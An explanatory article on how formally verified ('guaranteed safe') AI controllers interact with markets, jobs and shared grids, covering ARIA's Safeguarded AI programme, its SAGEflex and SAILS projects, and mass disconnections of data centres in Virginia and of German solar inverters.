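# Economic and social effects of provably safe automation at scale

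## What a safety proof for an automated system covers

Provably safe automation means giving a technical job, such as balancing a power grid or planning deliveries, to software that comes with a mathematical proof that it stays within stated limits. It grew out of formal verification, a branch of computer science in which engineers use deduction as well as trial runs to show that a program or circuit behaves correctly. Parts of aviation and rail already use formal verification. Some AI researchers now want to apply it to far more capable systems, so that an operator could let an AI run part of a grid without having to trust that it will behave well.

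The economic and social effects of provably safe automation are the changes in prices, jobs and people's habits when very many proven systems run at once. A safety proof about one machine usually does not include prices, jobs or people, so it is far from obvious that it can settle anything about these effects.

### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) groups several research agendas under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Each such system has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings that takes the current state and an action and returns what may happen next. The *safety specification* formally states which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* checks the system against the specification within the world model. Its strongest possible result is a *safety proof*, a mathematical argument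 that others can check and that covers every case the model allows. Testing cannot provide this coverage, since testers may try a million inputs and still miss one that causes harm. The framework also includes weaker results, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of harm.

In the formal definition, the specification is a function $\psi(\pi, m)$ with a value between 0 and 1, where $\pi$ is the policy, the rule that turns past observations into the next action, and $m$ is the world model. The verifier computes or estimates this value, and the system qualifies if the value lies in a permitted range. The main limitation is that the value depends only on the policy and the model, so if $m$ leaves out something that matters, $\psi(\pi, m)$ can equal 1 and the machine can still do damage.

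Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the model behind a safety proof may be wrong, and they calculate how this weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy proven safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Software that acts once a minute takes 525,600 steps in a year, so if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety for the whole year is only about 59%.

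### One battery in one house

Suppose a *controller* (software that repeatedly observes a process and acts on it) decides every minute how fast to charge or discharge a 10 kWh home battery. It buys power when prices are low and uses the stored power when prices are high. The numbers below are illustrative, though the 45 °C ceiling matches the one in *Repair-before-veto control for safe lithium-ion fast charging* (2026).

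Let $s_k$ be the stored energy at minute $k$, $T_k$ the battery's temperature, and $u_k$ the power in kilowatts that the controller orders, positive for charging and negative for discharging. The battery must hold between 1 and 9 kWh and stay at or below 45 °C. Writing $x_k = (s_k, T_k)$, the safe set is

$$S = \{(s,T) : 1 \le s \le 9,\; T \le 45\}.$$

The wiring adds a limit of 25 amps on the current $I_k = 1000\,u_k / V_k$, where $V_k$ is the voltage at the house.

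The world model consists of two equations, with $h = 1/60$ of an hour:

$$s_{k+1} = s_k + h\,u_k, \qquad T_{k+1} = T_k + h\,\big(a u_k^2 - 0.6\,(T_k - E_k) + w_k\big).$$

Current heats the battery (the term $a u_k^2$), the surrounding air at temperature $E_k$ cools it, and $w_k$ is heating or cooling that the engineers could not explain. They assume the air never exceeds 40 °C, $w_k$ never exceeds 2 °C per hour in either direction, and the voltage never falls below 207.

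Each minute the controller discards every power level above 5 kW and every one that could break a limit by the next minute under the worst conditions the model permits. It then picks the cheapest of what is left. The proof goes by induction. Suppose the limits hold now. The controller needs at least one permissible choice, and zero power always qualifies: the stored energy stays put, no current flows, and a battery at 45 °C loses at least $0.6 \times 5 = 3$ °C per hour to the air while gaining at most 2 from unexplained heating. A cooler battery has more room still. So the limits hold a minute later, and the argument repeats. At 5 kW and 207 volts the current is 24.2 amps, which the wiring can take. In symbols, for every sequence of prices $p_k$,

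$$x_0 \in S \;\Rightarrow\; x_k \in S \;\text{ and }\; |I_k| \le 25 \quad \text{for all } k,$$

provided that $E_k \le 40$, $|w_k| \le 2$ and $V_k \ge 207$.

That is all the engineers have proved. They have assumed that the grid will supply or absorb up to 5 kW at any minute, at an acceptable voltage, whatever the controller does. The safety proof needs no assumption about the price, since $p_k$ appears in neither equation; the controller uses it only to choose among safe actions. The estimate of the owner's savings, however, assumes a fixed list of prices that the battery's own purchases do not change. Neither the proof nor the savings estimate includes other batteries, the neighbours' bills, the income of the nearest power station or the household's habits.

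*Improving Fast Charging Safety With Core Temperature Estimation Via Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (Ahamed and Roy, 2026) derives conditions under which a fast-charging controller keeps a lithium-ion cell within limits on charge, voltage, and core and surface temperature. Core temperature can't be measured directly in use, so a small neural network estimates it, and the proof allows for the estimate's error. The proof's variables are all electrical or thermal, and its guarantee explicitly assumes that all the model's uncertainties stay within known bounds.

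*Repair-before-veto control for safe lithium-ion fast charging* uses a weaker standard than proof. A controller must charge a cell from 15% to 80% without the cell exceeding 45 °C, and its score is the share of nine combinations of air temperature and cooling health in which it succeeds. A perfect score is good evidence about those nine combinations, whereas a proof covers every condition in a range. Both are *component guarantees*, which are safety proofs or passed safety requirements for one system in its assumed surroundings.

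### A million batteries

A million such batteries charging together draw 5 GW. For comparison, all the grid batteries operating in Great Britain totalled 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. Each house's proof still holds, but *aggregate effects* can now appear. These are changes in prices, employment, behaviour or shared infrastructure that arise only when many systems act together, as when a street's transformer overheats because forty houses start charging at 2 a.m.

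Cheap power starts at the same minute for everyone on the same tariff, so identical controllers tend to act at the same time. Suppose each charging battery lowers the voltage on its street by 0.8 volts. Forty charging at once lower it from 230 to 198 volts, and at that voltage 5 kW requires 25.3 amps, more than the wiring limit. The theorem is still correct mathematics, but its premise $V_k \ge 207$ is now false in all forty houses because every controller did what its designers intended. For such cases, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a monitor that compares incoming data with the model and switches to a simpler backup when they disagree. A monitor that stops charging at 207 volts would protect the wiring, but the battery's specification does not cover whether the grid can cope when a great many batteries stop at once.

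A system's actions can also move the price it faces. The *price-taker assumption* is that they do not, and the owner of one battery can reasonably rely on it when working out savings from tomorrow's tariff. According to *The Theory of Storage in a Power System with Stochastic Demand* (2025), most research on storage relies on it too. *A Decision-Focused Predict-then-Bid Framework for Strategic Energy Storage* (2025) instead adds to the price a term that grows with the storage's own demand and is zero when the storage does nothing. If electricity costs £60 per MWh at night and £140 in the evening, and each extra gigawatt of demand raises the price by £8, a single 5 kW battery shifts the price by £0.00004. A million such batteries raise the night price by £40 when they charge and lower the evening price by £40 when they discharge. This removes the £80 gap from which every owner meant to profit,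 even though no limit has been broken and every premise of the safety proof still holds.

In the British market where the grid operator corrects last-minute imbalances, the assumption that batteries are price-takers, too small to affect the price, has stopped being right for the fleet, although it remains about right for each battery. *Decarbonising price formation* (Dalton and O'Sullivan, 2026) identifies which unit set the price in each of 50,684 half-hour periods. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last of 2025, the share of periods in which batteries set the price rose from 0.8% to 36.2% when the system had too much power and from 3.2% to 26.9% when it had too little. Yet no single battery was among the year's fifteen most frequent price-setters, and the five leading batteries' share of the battery total fell from 33.8% to 13.8%.

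These are commercial grid batteries, and the study examines their prices rather than any safety proof. That hardly weakens the comparison, because the effect comes from charging and discharging, which a battery with a safety proof also does. By 2025 the batteries' actions were around £9 to £10 per MWh better priced than the next available alternatives. They remained scarce in the most expensive 5% of shortage periods, so they influenced routine prices more than peaks. The change came faster in Germany. *Storage Participation in Electricity Markets* (2025) reports that batteries began supplying frequency reserve (standby power that corrects small imbalances) at scale in 2020, and that within three years their capacity exceeded what the grid operators needed and pushed the price down.

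A *pecuniary externality* is a gain or loss that reaches others only through changed prices or wages. For example, when batteries lower the evening price of electricity, a gas plant earns less and a household with no battery pays less. Economists usually treat these effects differently from physical damage, such as smoke or a burnt cable, because one party's loss is largely another's gain. A safety specification could therefore reasonably leave them out, but it would then omit most of what a power station's workforce cares about.

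*Human response* is what people and firms do differently because the automation is there. For example, a family that used to run the dryer at night may start running it at six in the evening once the battery covers the cost. Some responses make the proof's assumptions false. An owner who hears that the battery is provably safe from overheating may move it into a closed cupboard, where the cooling rate is no longer 0.6. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a safety assessment based on a million uneventful miles may no longer hold if human drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them.

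### Why builders choose problems without people in them

Adding the household to the model is difficult because, according to the framework paper, a model of human behaviour that was both readable and highly accurate would itself be a general artificial intelligence. The paper instead proposes listing a set of things each person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This adds no difficulty for the battery, because its two equations stay the same whichever appliances a family runs. But a specification such as "the evening price stays below £150" would be almost impossible to prove this way, because a million households free to do anything could all switch on their ovens at once.

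Builders look for jobs that suit a safety proof. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a British funding programme, says an early demonstration should involve a phenomenon that scientists already broadly understand and whose course does not depend on tiny differences in starting conditions. The data should be free of systemic bias or come with a plan for dealing with it, and the safety specifications should focus on harm that could originate within the system itself. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework paper, makes a similar distinction in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She considers electrical grids and supply chains a good fit, but not chatbots. She also excludes problems that depend on what individuals do, unless their actions average out in a crowd.

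Modelling only the physics of a power grid or supply chain is sensible engineering, but it leaves out the millions of people who respond to prices in these systems. The framework does not require a builder to model those responses. Its world model must include all effects relevant to the safety specification, so if the specification covers only temperature and current, the electricity price counts as irrelevant. The framework allows a wider specification, and the paper says that society should ideally settle the risk criteria through collective deliberation, but prices would be covered only if someone asked for them to be included.

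### Inexact but sound

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the whole approach, objects more generally that any proof will concern a severely simplified and uncertain representation of the world, never the world itself. Ammann accepts this but argues that it doesn't defeat the approach, because a model can be true without being exact. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the actual temperature is 20 or 49. Such a model is called a *sound overapproximation*. It is deliberately broad, so that it includes everything that can really happen, and possibly more. A specification that holds for everything in the model therefore holds for reality too.

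For the battery, the reply seems right. "Air at or below 40 °C, unexplained heating of at most 2 °C per hour" is crude, but an engineer can check it. However, a model can be sound and still tell you very little. The battery proof uses the broadest possible model of the price, since it holds for any price, so nobody can learn from it how a million batteries will affect the price. In the discussion under Ammann's essay, one participant in the workshop where the framework paper took shape called it "risible" to claim that broad models with real content are feasible even for the safety properties. *Epistemic Traps (2026)* describes the opposite problem, a model that is too narrow: a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the true dynamics lie outside the whole class of models under consideration, as they did, with milder results, for the forty houses at 198 volts.

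How much this matters in practice depends on what fleets of machines have done, and most of the well-documented fleets had no formal proof, but only met their own design rules or passed their safety tests. Some fleets caused trouble even though every machine followed its rule, and a proof that the machines follow that rule would not have prevented it. When a machine broke its rule, a proof might have prevented the trouble, so the case has little bearing on proven systems. Even in the first kind of case, preparing a proof might have helped, because an engineer who had to write down a world model might have noticed the missing variable or chosen a broader specification than the rule the machines followed. How likely that was differs a good deal between a solar inverter and a trading program.

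## The British programme to build controllers with safety proofs

The main practical attempt at this kind of automation is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. David Dalrymple, lead author of the framework paper, wrote its founding thesis in 2024 and was the first director. Work began that summer and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple wanted to show that safety proofs make economic sense, so the programme started with power grids and supply chains, where success would also have had large effects on prices and jobs.

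### The gatekeeper plan

Under the original plan, an AI system would propose a controller for an industrial job, and a "gatekeeper" would decide whether the controller could run. The gatekeeper would combine a world model and a safety specification with machine-learning components that search for a good policy and generate a proof about it. It would then monitor the controller in operation. Dalrymple divided the work into mathematical tools for writing the models, machine learning (through an £18 million grant for a non-profit organisation), and trial applications.

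In Dalrymple's August 2024 call for applications, ARIA sought trial uses that would challenge the claim that guaranteed safe AI adds no economic value beyond ordinary AI. Suggested uses included balancing electricity supply and demand minute by minute, routing buses and delivery vans, sharing out radio capacity in phone networks, and adjusting clinical trials as results come in. The stretch goal was for an operator to be using such a system in real work by 2028.

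Two of the selection criteria are in tension. Successful deployment across the whole domain had to be worth billions of pounds, yet the job could not depend on unsolved science. Saving billions in electricity or freight would almost certainly change their prices, and how people respond to new prices is far from settled. A team could meet both criteria by leaving the market out of its model. The call went further for one suggested application, vaccine and drug supply, where it recommended basing specifications on public-health outcomes instead of profit.

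ARIA set aside £5.4 million for a first phase with about ten teams, who were to write models and specifications by hand, gather data and prepare a series of test problems of increasing difficulty. The proof-generating tools would be used on the applications only in a second phase, when two to four teams would share just over £8 million. Without those tools, the first phase could not be expected to produce a proven controller, so the two projects below should be judged as preparation.

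### SAGEflex: a thousand homes on one feeder

SAGEflex, a project at the University of Oxford, was similar to the example of the million batteries. It ran from February 2025 to 26 May 2026 under Thomas Morstyn, a power-systems engineer, with Jakob Foerster, who works on AI agents that learn together. Britain expects to connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries over the next decade. Small changes in when these devices run could provide as much flexibility as several large power stations.

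A control room can't easily schedule all these devices. It would have to solve a very large optimisation problem under uncertain weather and demand, collect data from every house and return each instruction in time. Its operators would also learn a lot about what people do at home. Devices can instead exchange messages until they reach a joint plan, but this takes many rounds and sometimes converges badly. Or a company can pool thousands of devices and offer the pool to the grid operator, who then needs an accurate description of what the pool can do.

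The Oxford team preferred multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many programs learn by trial and error in a shared simulation and then act separately. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, a lack of safety guarantees had kept the industry from adopting this method. The team therefore promised rigorous safety specifications, a graded set of test problems and a software platform that would eventually work with ARIA's gatekeeper.

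The project's main published result, *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026), uses a related method. The paper simulated 1,000 homes on a standard test model of a local distribution network. A third of the homes had a battery, a third a heat pump and a third a small generator. Each home had its own tiny neural network, with one hidden layer of 16 neurons. Every 15 minutes, the neural network set the device's power based on eight local readings, such as the time, the price, the outdoor temperature and the voltage at the house. The homes did not communicate after training.

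During training, a computer simulated whole days, calculated the voltage at every point of the network and worked out how a small change in each home's power would alter the worst violation. Leaving out some scaling and the penalties for things like a battery that ends the day too empty, it adjusted all the networks' parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{96} C_t(\theta) + \lambda\, V(\theta)\Big], \qquad \text{then set} \quad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha V\big).$$

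Here $C_t$ is the total cost to all homes in quarter-hour $t$, $V$ measures how far voltages stray outside their limits, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of violation. The penalty starts at zero and rises, at a speed set by $\alpha$, for as long as violations persist. The whole process took 15 minutes on one graphics card. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over simulated days, so a good result can still include days when the controller performs badly.

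The network's voltage limits were 5% above and below nominal. On one test day, homes whose controllers were trained without the voltage penalty all responded to the same afternoon price peak by using less power and exporting more, and the voltage peaked at 8.6% above nominal. With the penalty, it peaked at 5.95%. On a 230-volt supply, those peaks would be about 250 and 244 volts, both above the upper limit of 241.5. The penalty raised the homes' costs that day by about 6%, from $4,452 to $4,724.

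The run without the penalty shows a small-scale aggregate effect. The simulated devices in every home stayed within their own energy, temperature and ramping limits, but the shared network exceeded its limits. Many homes exporting at once pushed the voltage up, whereas the forty charging batteries in the earlier example pulled it down. Zhou and colleagues removed most of the problem by including the network in the model, which a builder can do if the network operator supplies the data. This is encouraging for anyone who wants proofs to cover shared networks.

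It is still not a safety proof. These policies broke the 5% limit on the test day, so no proof that they stay within it can exist, and a verifier would have to reject them. A looser limit might be provable, since networks this small are relatively easy to analyse, but the 31-day January test does not prove one.

The simulation used past prices from Octopus Energy's Agile tariff, a British tariff that changes every half-hour, and the homes' behaviour could not affect them. Household demand, such as electricity for cooking, came from recordings, so it did not respond to prices. Under these conditions, the trained homes spent about 12% less over the month than a baseline in which batteries sat idle, heat pumps held a constant temperature and generators ran at full power all day. That baseline is easy to beat, since running a generator at full power often costs more than it earns.

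The price-taker assumption is fine for a thousand homes, but Morstyn's ambition was national. In the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, he expected the work to help lower customers' energy bills. It may well do so, but the 12% would not apply to millions of homes, because they would move prices as the million batteries did.

*ARIA SAGEflex*, the project page from Morstyn's laboratory, PSAL, lists one other key output, a method for AI data centres to help steady the grid by limiting their processors' power. SAGEflex thus produced a useful coordination method but not the guarantee it was set up to produce.

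### SAILS: medicines that must arrive cold and on time

The logistics project, SAILS, has made less technical progress but learned more about the people involved. HASH, a software start-up, leads it with computer scientists at Oxford. They chose biopharmaceutical supply chains because a late or spoiled delivery can harm a patient. For HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, the team held more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies and identified six possible uses.

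One controller would manage shipments of medicines that must stay between 2 and 8 °C. Its world model would include the weather along the route, alternative routes, how fast the product degrades and the stock available to replace it. If a shipment was likely to get too warm, the controller could reroute it or hold it in a cold store. The specification would forbid actions that raise the risk of overheating, deliver a product that has failed or still awaits assessment, or divert stock from a more urgent destination to a less urgent one.

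Another proposed controller would respond to drug shortages. Before protecting the supply of one drug, it would estimate the disruption to others that need the same factory or lorries, and its safety rules would prevent disproportionate harm to particular regions or groups of patients. These safeguards cover a broader range of side effects than the battery proof does, but the controller's model covers only the company's own network. If five manufacturers run such controllers during the same shortage, all five may try to book the same refrigerated air freight, changing the cost and delivery time that each controller had assumed.

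Many of the practitioners interviewed did not want full automation in the near term; they wanted to approve or edit each decision. Even when an AI tool made few errors, users who couldn't trace its reasoning often repeated the analysis by hand, so the tool saved no work. A proof they trusted would make this repetition unnecessary. That is the economic case for safety proofs, but it also means planners could lose their jobs, since they are needed partly because the tools lack this assurance. HASH puts automated action last in a six-step path to deployment. Judging by the obstacles it describes, many firms would first need years of work on data and decision support.

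Some of those obstacles concern the world model. In ARIA's June interview *HASH* (2026), HASH's founder, Dei Vilkinsons, said that a process people draw as ten steps may contain 50, with 20 branches, and that much of the important knowledge exists only in experts' heads. The team was running pilots and aimed to move from technical foundations to real-world applications the following year.

### Cybersecurity first

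By then Dalrymple had stopped the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme, shortly before applications closed, and ARIA had moved the money to the mathematical tools. He explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop. He already believed that the selection would probably end without a winner.

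It then cancelled the second phase of applications in energy, transport and supply chains, though the first-phase projects could finish and a few might get extensions. According to the website of Dalrymple's programme, the applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot, while developers might still have kept the riskiest models from open release, but rapid progress had disproved that hypothesis. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

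Ammann's May 2026 rewrite of Dalrymple's thesis puts cybersecurity first. She keeps energy, transport and supply chains as targets for when the tools mature, and leaves open whether ARIA will hold another call for applications in 2027. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a current £20 million call, for three to six teams, for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs.

The decision is easy to defend, given how fast AI has improved at both attacking software and proving theorems. Power grids should benefit too, since Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a proven firewall for the internet connections that now link power and water systems. But the decision is a loss for research on economic effects. Firewalls don't buy electricity or plan deliveries, so researchers would learn little from a million proven firewalls about how a million proven batteries would affect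 the evening price of electricity. The second phase was cancelled before any team could compare a proven controller with an ordinary one in a working market.

### Unemployment and the sharing of gains

The programme's founders considered these effects. In an October 2024 call for social scientists, Dalrymple assumes that success would automate economically valuable work, and asks how to redistribute the benefits justly and how to reduce or offset harms such as unemployment. A footnote suggests insurance for particular sectors or occupations, in enough detail for insurers or pension schemes to adopt.

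Such a scheme would collect £2 million a year from 10,000 delivery planners paying £200 each. If route-planning software replaced 3,000 of them in one year and each was owed £20,000, the scheme would need £60 million. Home insurance works because houses seldom all burn down at once, but proven software that is good enough for one firm is probably good enough for its competitors in the same year. An insurer would have to spread the risk over many occupations, build up reserves long before the software arrives, or get the state to cover the worst cases. The footnote only suggests the scheme and leaves these choices to applicants.

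The call offered £3.4 million for work that could influence the design of the systems, and explicitly excluded evaluation of their effects on society. ARIA planned to fund that evaluation in a second phase, after the systems had taken concrete shape. It expected this phase to open around late 2026, with £1 million, less than 2% of the programme's budget. In mid-November 2026 the only open call on the funding page of Dalrymple's former programme was the one for cybersecurity. The evaluation phase could still open, as the programme has about a year left, but there is now much less to evaluate because ARIA has postponed the systems most likely to affect prices and jobs.

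Dalrymple's programme chose six projects for its first phase, and none has employment or prices in its title. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI works on AI that follows the law. Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations works on the governance of AI research organisations. A team from Birmingham and the German research centre CISPA is developing ways to verify safety without revealing private data. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute are trying to build a field around better formal models of society, which is the project closest to economics.

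The remaining two projects could matter indirectly. Markus Brill at Warwick studies how to combine people's conflicting safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation works on public deliberation about specifications. If a specification covers prices only when someone asks for it, a fair procedure for making such requests would be useful. But participants would also need some estimate of how a fleet would affect their bills before they could sensibly choose a limit, and the procedure wouldn't provide one.

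Ammann's version of the thesis keeps the question of how to share benefits broadly and avoid leaving the harms as externalities, but drops the 2024 references to unemployment and insurance. It also adds macroeconomic modelling to a list of scientific uses, alongside climate and epidemiology. For these uses, she writes, the aim may have to shift "from correctness to consistency", and the goal is better models for human decisions, not autonomous controllers.

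Consistency is a weaker standard, but checking for it would catch a real mistake. Suppose a company tells each battery owner to expect a profit from an £80 gap between night and evening prices, while the grid operator assumes that the same batteries will close the gap. Both calculations can be free of errors. If an analyst combined them in one formal model, a checker would find that the gap cannot be £80 and zero at once, and someone would have to revise the promised profit. The checker could not determine the true size of the gap, since a model in which the batteries close half of it may be just as consistent as one in which they close it all. Economists need data from real markets to estimate that.

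## Data centres and solar panels that protected themselves and disturbed the grid

An aggregate effect can appear without a market or any human response. Three times between July 2024 and July 2026, data centres in Virginia disconnected from the public grid together and switched to their own backup power. Protective equipment in each building had reacted to the same disturbance, with no change in prices or in anyone's habits. German engineers had found a similar hazard in solar panels in 2011, early enough to reduce it before it caused a blackout. In both countries, the machines followed rules that made sense for one machine but took no account of the others.

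A grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles per second (hertz, Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe, rises when power stations supply more than customers use and falls when they supply less. It is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid. Voltage varies more from place to place. It collapses near a short circuit and rises when customers disconnect, because the lines then carry less power and lose less voltage along the way.

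### Six dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230 kV line and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds and then reconnected it, as they usually do, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each reconnection caused another short circuit. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, lists six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each time, the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for about a twentieth of a second.

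A data centre can't tolerate even that, so it has batteries that take over instantly. In the simplest design, the load returns to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some sites instead use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff usually have to switch the load back by hand. Many sites also counted voltage dips, and typically three within a minute sent the whole site to backup power until someone reconnected it manually. This rule is reasonable for one building, since the batteries can only bridge short gaps and repeated dips may mean a longer outage is coming.

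A data centre with the counting rule disconnects from the grid when it counts three voltage dips within a minute. The same dips reach neighbouring sites, so those with the rule disconnect together and the grid loses their combined demand at once. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand dropped off at that moment and stayed off for hours. The total loss was around 1,500 MW, all from data centres.

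Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage peaked at 7% above nominal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitor banks, which raise the voltage when demand is heavy. Neither the frequency nor the voltage reached a dangerous level, but NERC noted that grid planners, who had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, had not planned for losing so many customers at once.

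### 22 July 2026

A second loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025. The third, much larger loss began at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a conductor pulled out of its metal sleeve on another 230 kV line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the sleeve overheat. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) sets out the preliminary findings of PJM, the regional grid operator, and Dominion, the local utility. The switches again cut off the line within a few hundredths of a second and tried to reconnect it. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected from the grid, and another 1,099 MW of load disconnected about a minute later.

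Dominion's load fell by a net 3,869 MW, or 22%. Frequency rose to 60.092 Hz, an increase almost twice that of 2024. PJM ordered power stations to produce less and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, while the standard allows 30. Capacitor banks switched off automatically, operators took further steps to lower the voltage, and the data centres returned within half an hour. The investigators found that all the grid's protection systems had worked as designed.

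According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, the departure of the first group caused the high voltage that drove out the second. The second wave was 0.37 times the size of the first. That ratio is a rough *feedback gain*, meaning the size of a disturbance after one trip round a loop, relative to its size before. If every wave set off another in the same proportion, the total loss would approach

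$$\frac{2970}{1 - 0.37} \approx 4700 \text{ MW}.$$

In a simple linear loop, a gain above one would make each wave larger than the last until no data centres remained to leave.

The estimate deserves little weight. In Dominion's timeline, the line's last failed reconnections came 10 to 15 seconds before the second wave, so some of those sites may have disconnected because of the number of voltage dips they had counted. Disconnections also don't rise in proportion to voltage. A site set to disconnect at 10% above normal voltage stays connected at 9%, so the next wave could be zero or very large, depending on how many owners chose the same setting.

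### Would a safety proof have helped?

No data centre in these events is known to have had a safety proof, but their rules are simple enough to prove things about. A builder could take "the servers never lose power" as the safety specification. The world model would contain the batteries, the time a generator needs to start, and a grid voltage that can take any value at any time. Allowing every possible voltage is a sound overapproximation, as in the battery proof that held for every sequence of prices.

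Such a proof would have remained valid throughout 22 July. The forty houses charging at once had broken an assumption about voltage, but this proof would not have relied on one. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) observes that the transfer succeeded inside each building, although from outside the combined transfers looked like an uncoordinated protection scheme. A proof might even have encouraged the problem, because the specification does not penalize leaving the grid. A controller that disconnected at the first flicker would meet the specification just as well as one that waited.

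Dominion found that one data centre had fed current back into the faulty line. A broader specification for that site could have forbidden this, but the findings don't link it to the loss of the other sites, so preventing it would probably not have kept them on the grid.

### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

In Germany, the common signal was the grid's frequency. Until 2011, solar installations there had to switch off immediately if it reached 50.2 Hz. High frequency means too much generation, so switching some off is the right response. The rule also had a safety purpose. *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2013), a study by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, explains that an abnormal frequency can mean that a neighbourhood has been disconnected from the main network. Generators that keep its wires live can endanger people. Engineers had designed these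 local networks for customers who only consumed power.

Whether the rule helps depends on how many panels follow it. Suppose the grid has a surplus of $S$ and solar panels producing $P$ switch off. The imbalance becomes $S - P$. If 0.1 GW of solar switches off during a 2 GW surplus, the surplus falls to 1.9 GW. If 9 GW switches off, the surplus becomes a 7 GW shortage.

*Grid-related ancillary services*, from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), estimates that the country could have lost 9 GW of solar power at once. The reserve for all of continental Europe could cover 3 GW. Subsidies had multiplied the number of panels while the rule stayed the same, so the risk grew even though no single inverter, the device that converts a panel's output into grid current, had become more dangerous.

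The trouble might not have ended with one drop. If the frequency recovered and all the panels reconnected together, they could push it above 50.2 Hz again and shut themselves down again. DNV's *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, from a certification company, calls this the "yo-yo effect". The revised rule makes inverters reduce their output gradually as frequency rises. For illustration, suppose each gives up 4% of its output for every tenth of a hertz above 50.2:

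$$P(f) = P_0\,\big(1 - 0.4\,(f - 50.2)\big), \qquad f \ge 50.2.$$

At 50.3 Hz, a 9 GW fleet then sheds 0.36 GW instead of all 9 GW. If that is enough, the frequency stops rising and the remaining 8.64 GW stays on. Each inverter still acts without information about the others, but the total reduction now grows as the frequency rises.

Existing systems were harder to change than the rule for new panels. A 2012 measure covered about 400,000 of them, and roughly half had the new settings by August 2014, according to pv magazine. The work ran late because it involved grid operators, owners, installers and inverter manufacturers. Systems of 10 kW or less were exempt. The grid operators had to finance the refits. If each refit had cost €300, for example, the total would have been €120 million, whereas choosing a different setting at the factory would have cost almost nothing.

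ENTSO-E estimated that the German and Italian refits would reduce the wind and solar capacity disconnecting at 50.2 Hz across continental Europe from 19.2 GW to 8.7 GW, still above its safe maximum of 6 GW. There was a related problem at low frequency. BMWi estimated that 27 GW of capacity would switch off at 49.5 Hz, which would have made an existing shortage worse. Correcting this meant changing the settings at about 21,000 more plants.

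### Rules for staying connected

The usual remedy is a *ride-through requirement*, which obliges equipment to stay connected during voltage or frequency disturbances up to a stated size and length. Wind and solar plants in PJM's region also used to disconnect too readily, and in 2019 PJM and its stakeholders agreed on voluntary ride-through guidelines for them. Data centres then caused the same problem on the demand side. Emanuel Bernabeu, chair of PJM's operating committee, said of the July event, "They should not disconnect from the grid," according to PJM Inside Lines.

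FERC, the US energy regulator, issued *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) on 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss. The order required NERC to file initial standards for data centres and similar loads by 31 December 2026, and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. FERC wanted more certainty than NERC's voluntary timetable offered.

The initial standards leave out the central requirement, minimum ride-through performance, which should follow in 2027. The drafts that NERC (2026) opened for comment in August cover modelling data, operational data and communications, coordination of protection settings, and disturbance monitoring. By October the drafts had passed their final ballot but still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*).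 NERC had submitted its proposal to FERC by early December (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

PJM has moved faster on ride-through. On 16 November it asked FERC to approve voltage and frequency requirements that would take effect on 16 January 2027 (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026). New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would have at least a year. So even if FERC agrees, a data centre that left the grid in July could keep its settings until January 2028. PJM already serves about 10 GW of such load and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. PJM believes the requirements would have reduced the impact of the July event, which is plausible because they target the behaviour that caused it.

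Texas is further along. The first facilities built to its ride-through standard are about to start operating, according to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper runs a company that sells power equipment to data centres. It is too early to know how the facilities will perform in a real fault.

A common threshold also carries a risk, since it is what made the German panels dangerous. If every data centre must withstand the same dip and many owners choose to withstand nothing worse, a slightly deeper dip could disconnect more load than in 2026. Such dips should be much rarer, so the rule is still worth having. Germany's gradual reduction suits solar panels better than servers, which need a steady supply, but data centres could at least reconnect gradually. NERC warned after the 2024 event that uncontrolled reconnection could also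 cause trouble. PJM's limits on how fast large sites may change their demand have not yet been written.

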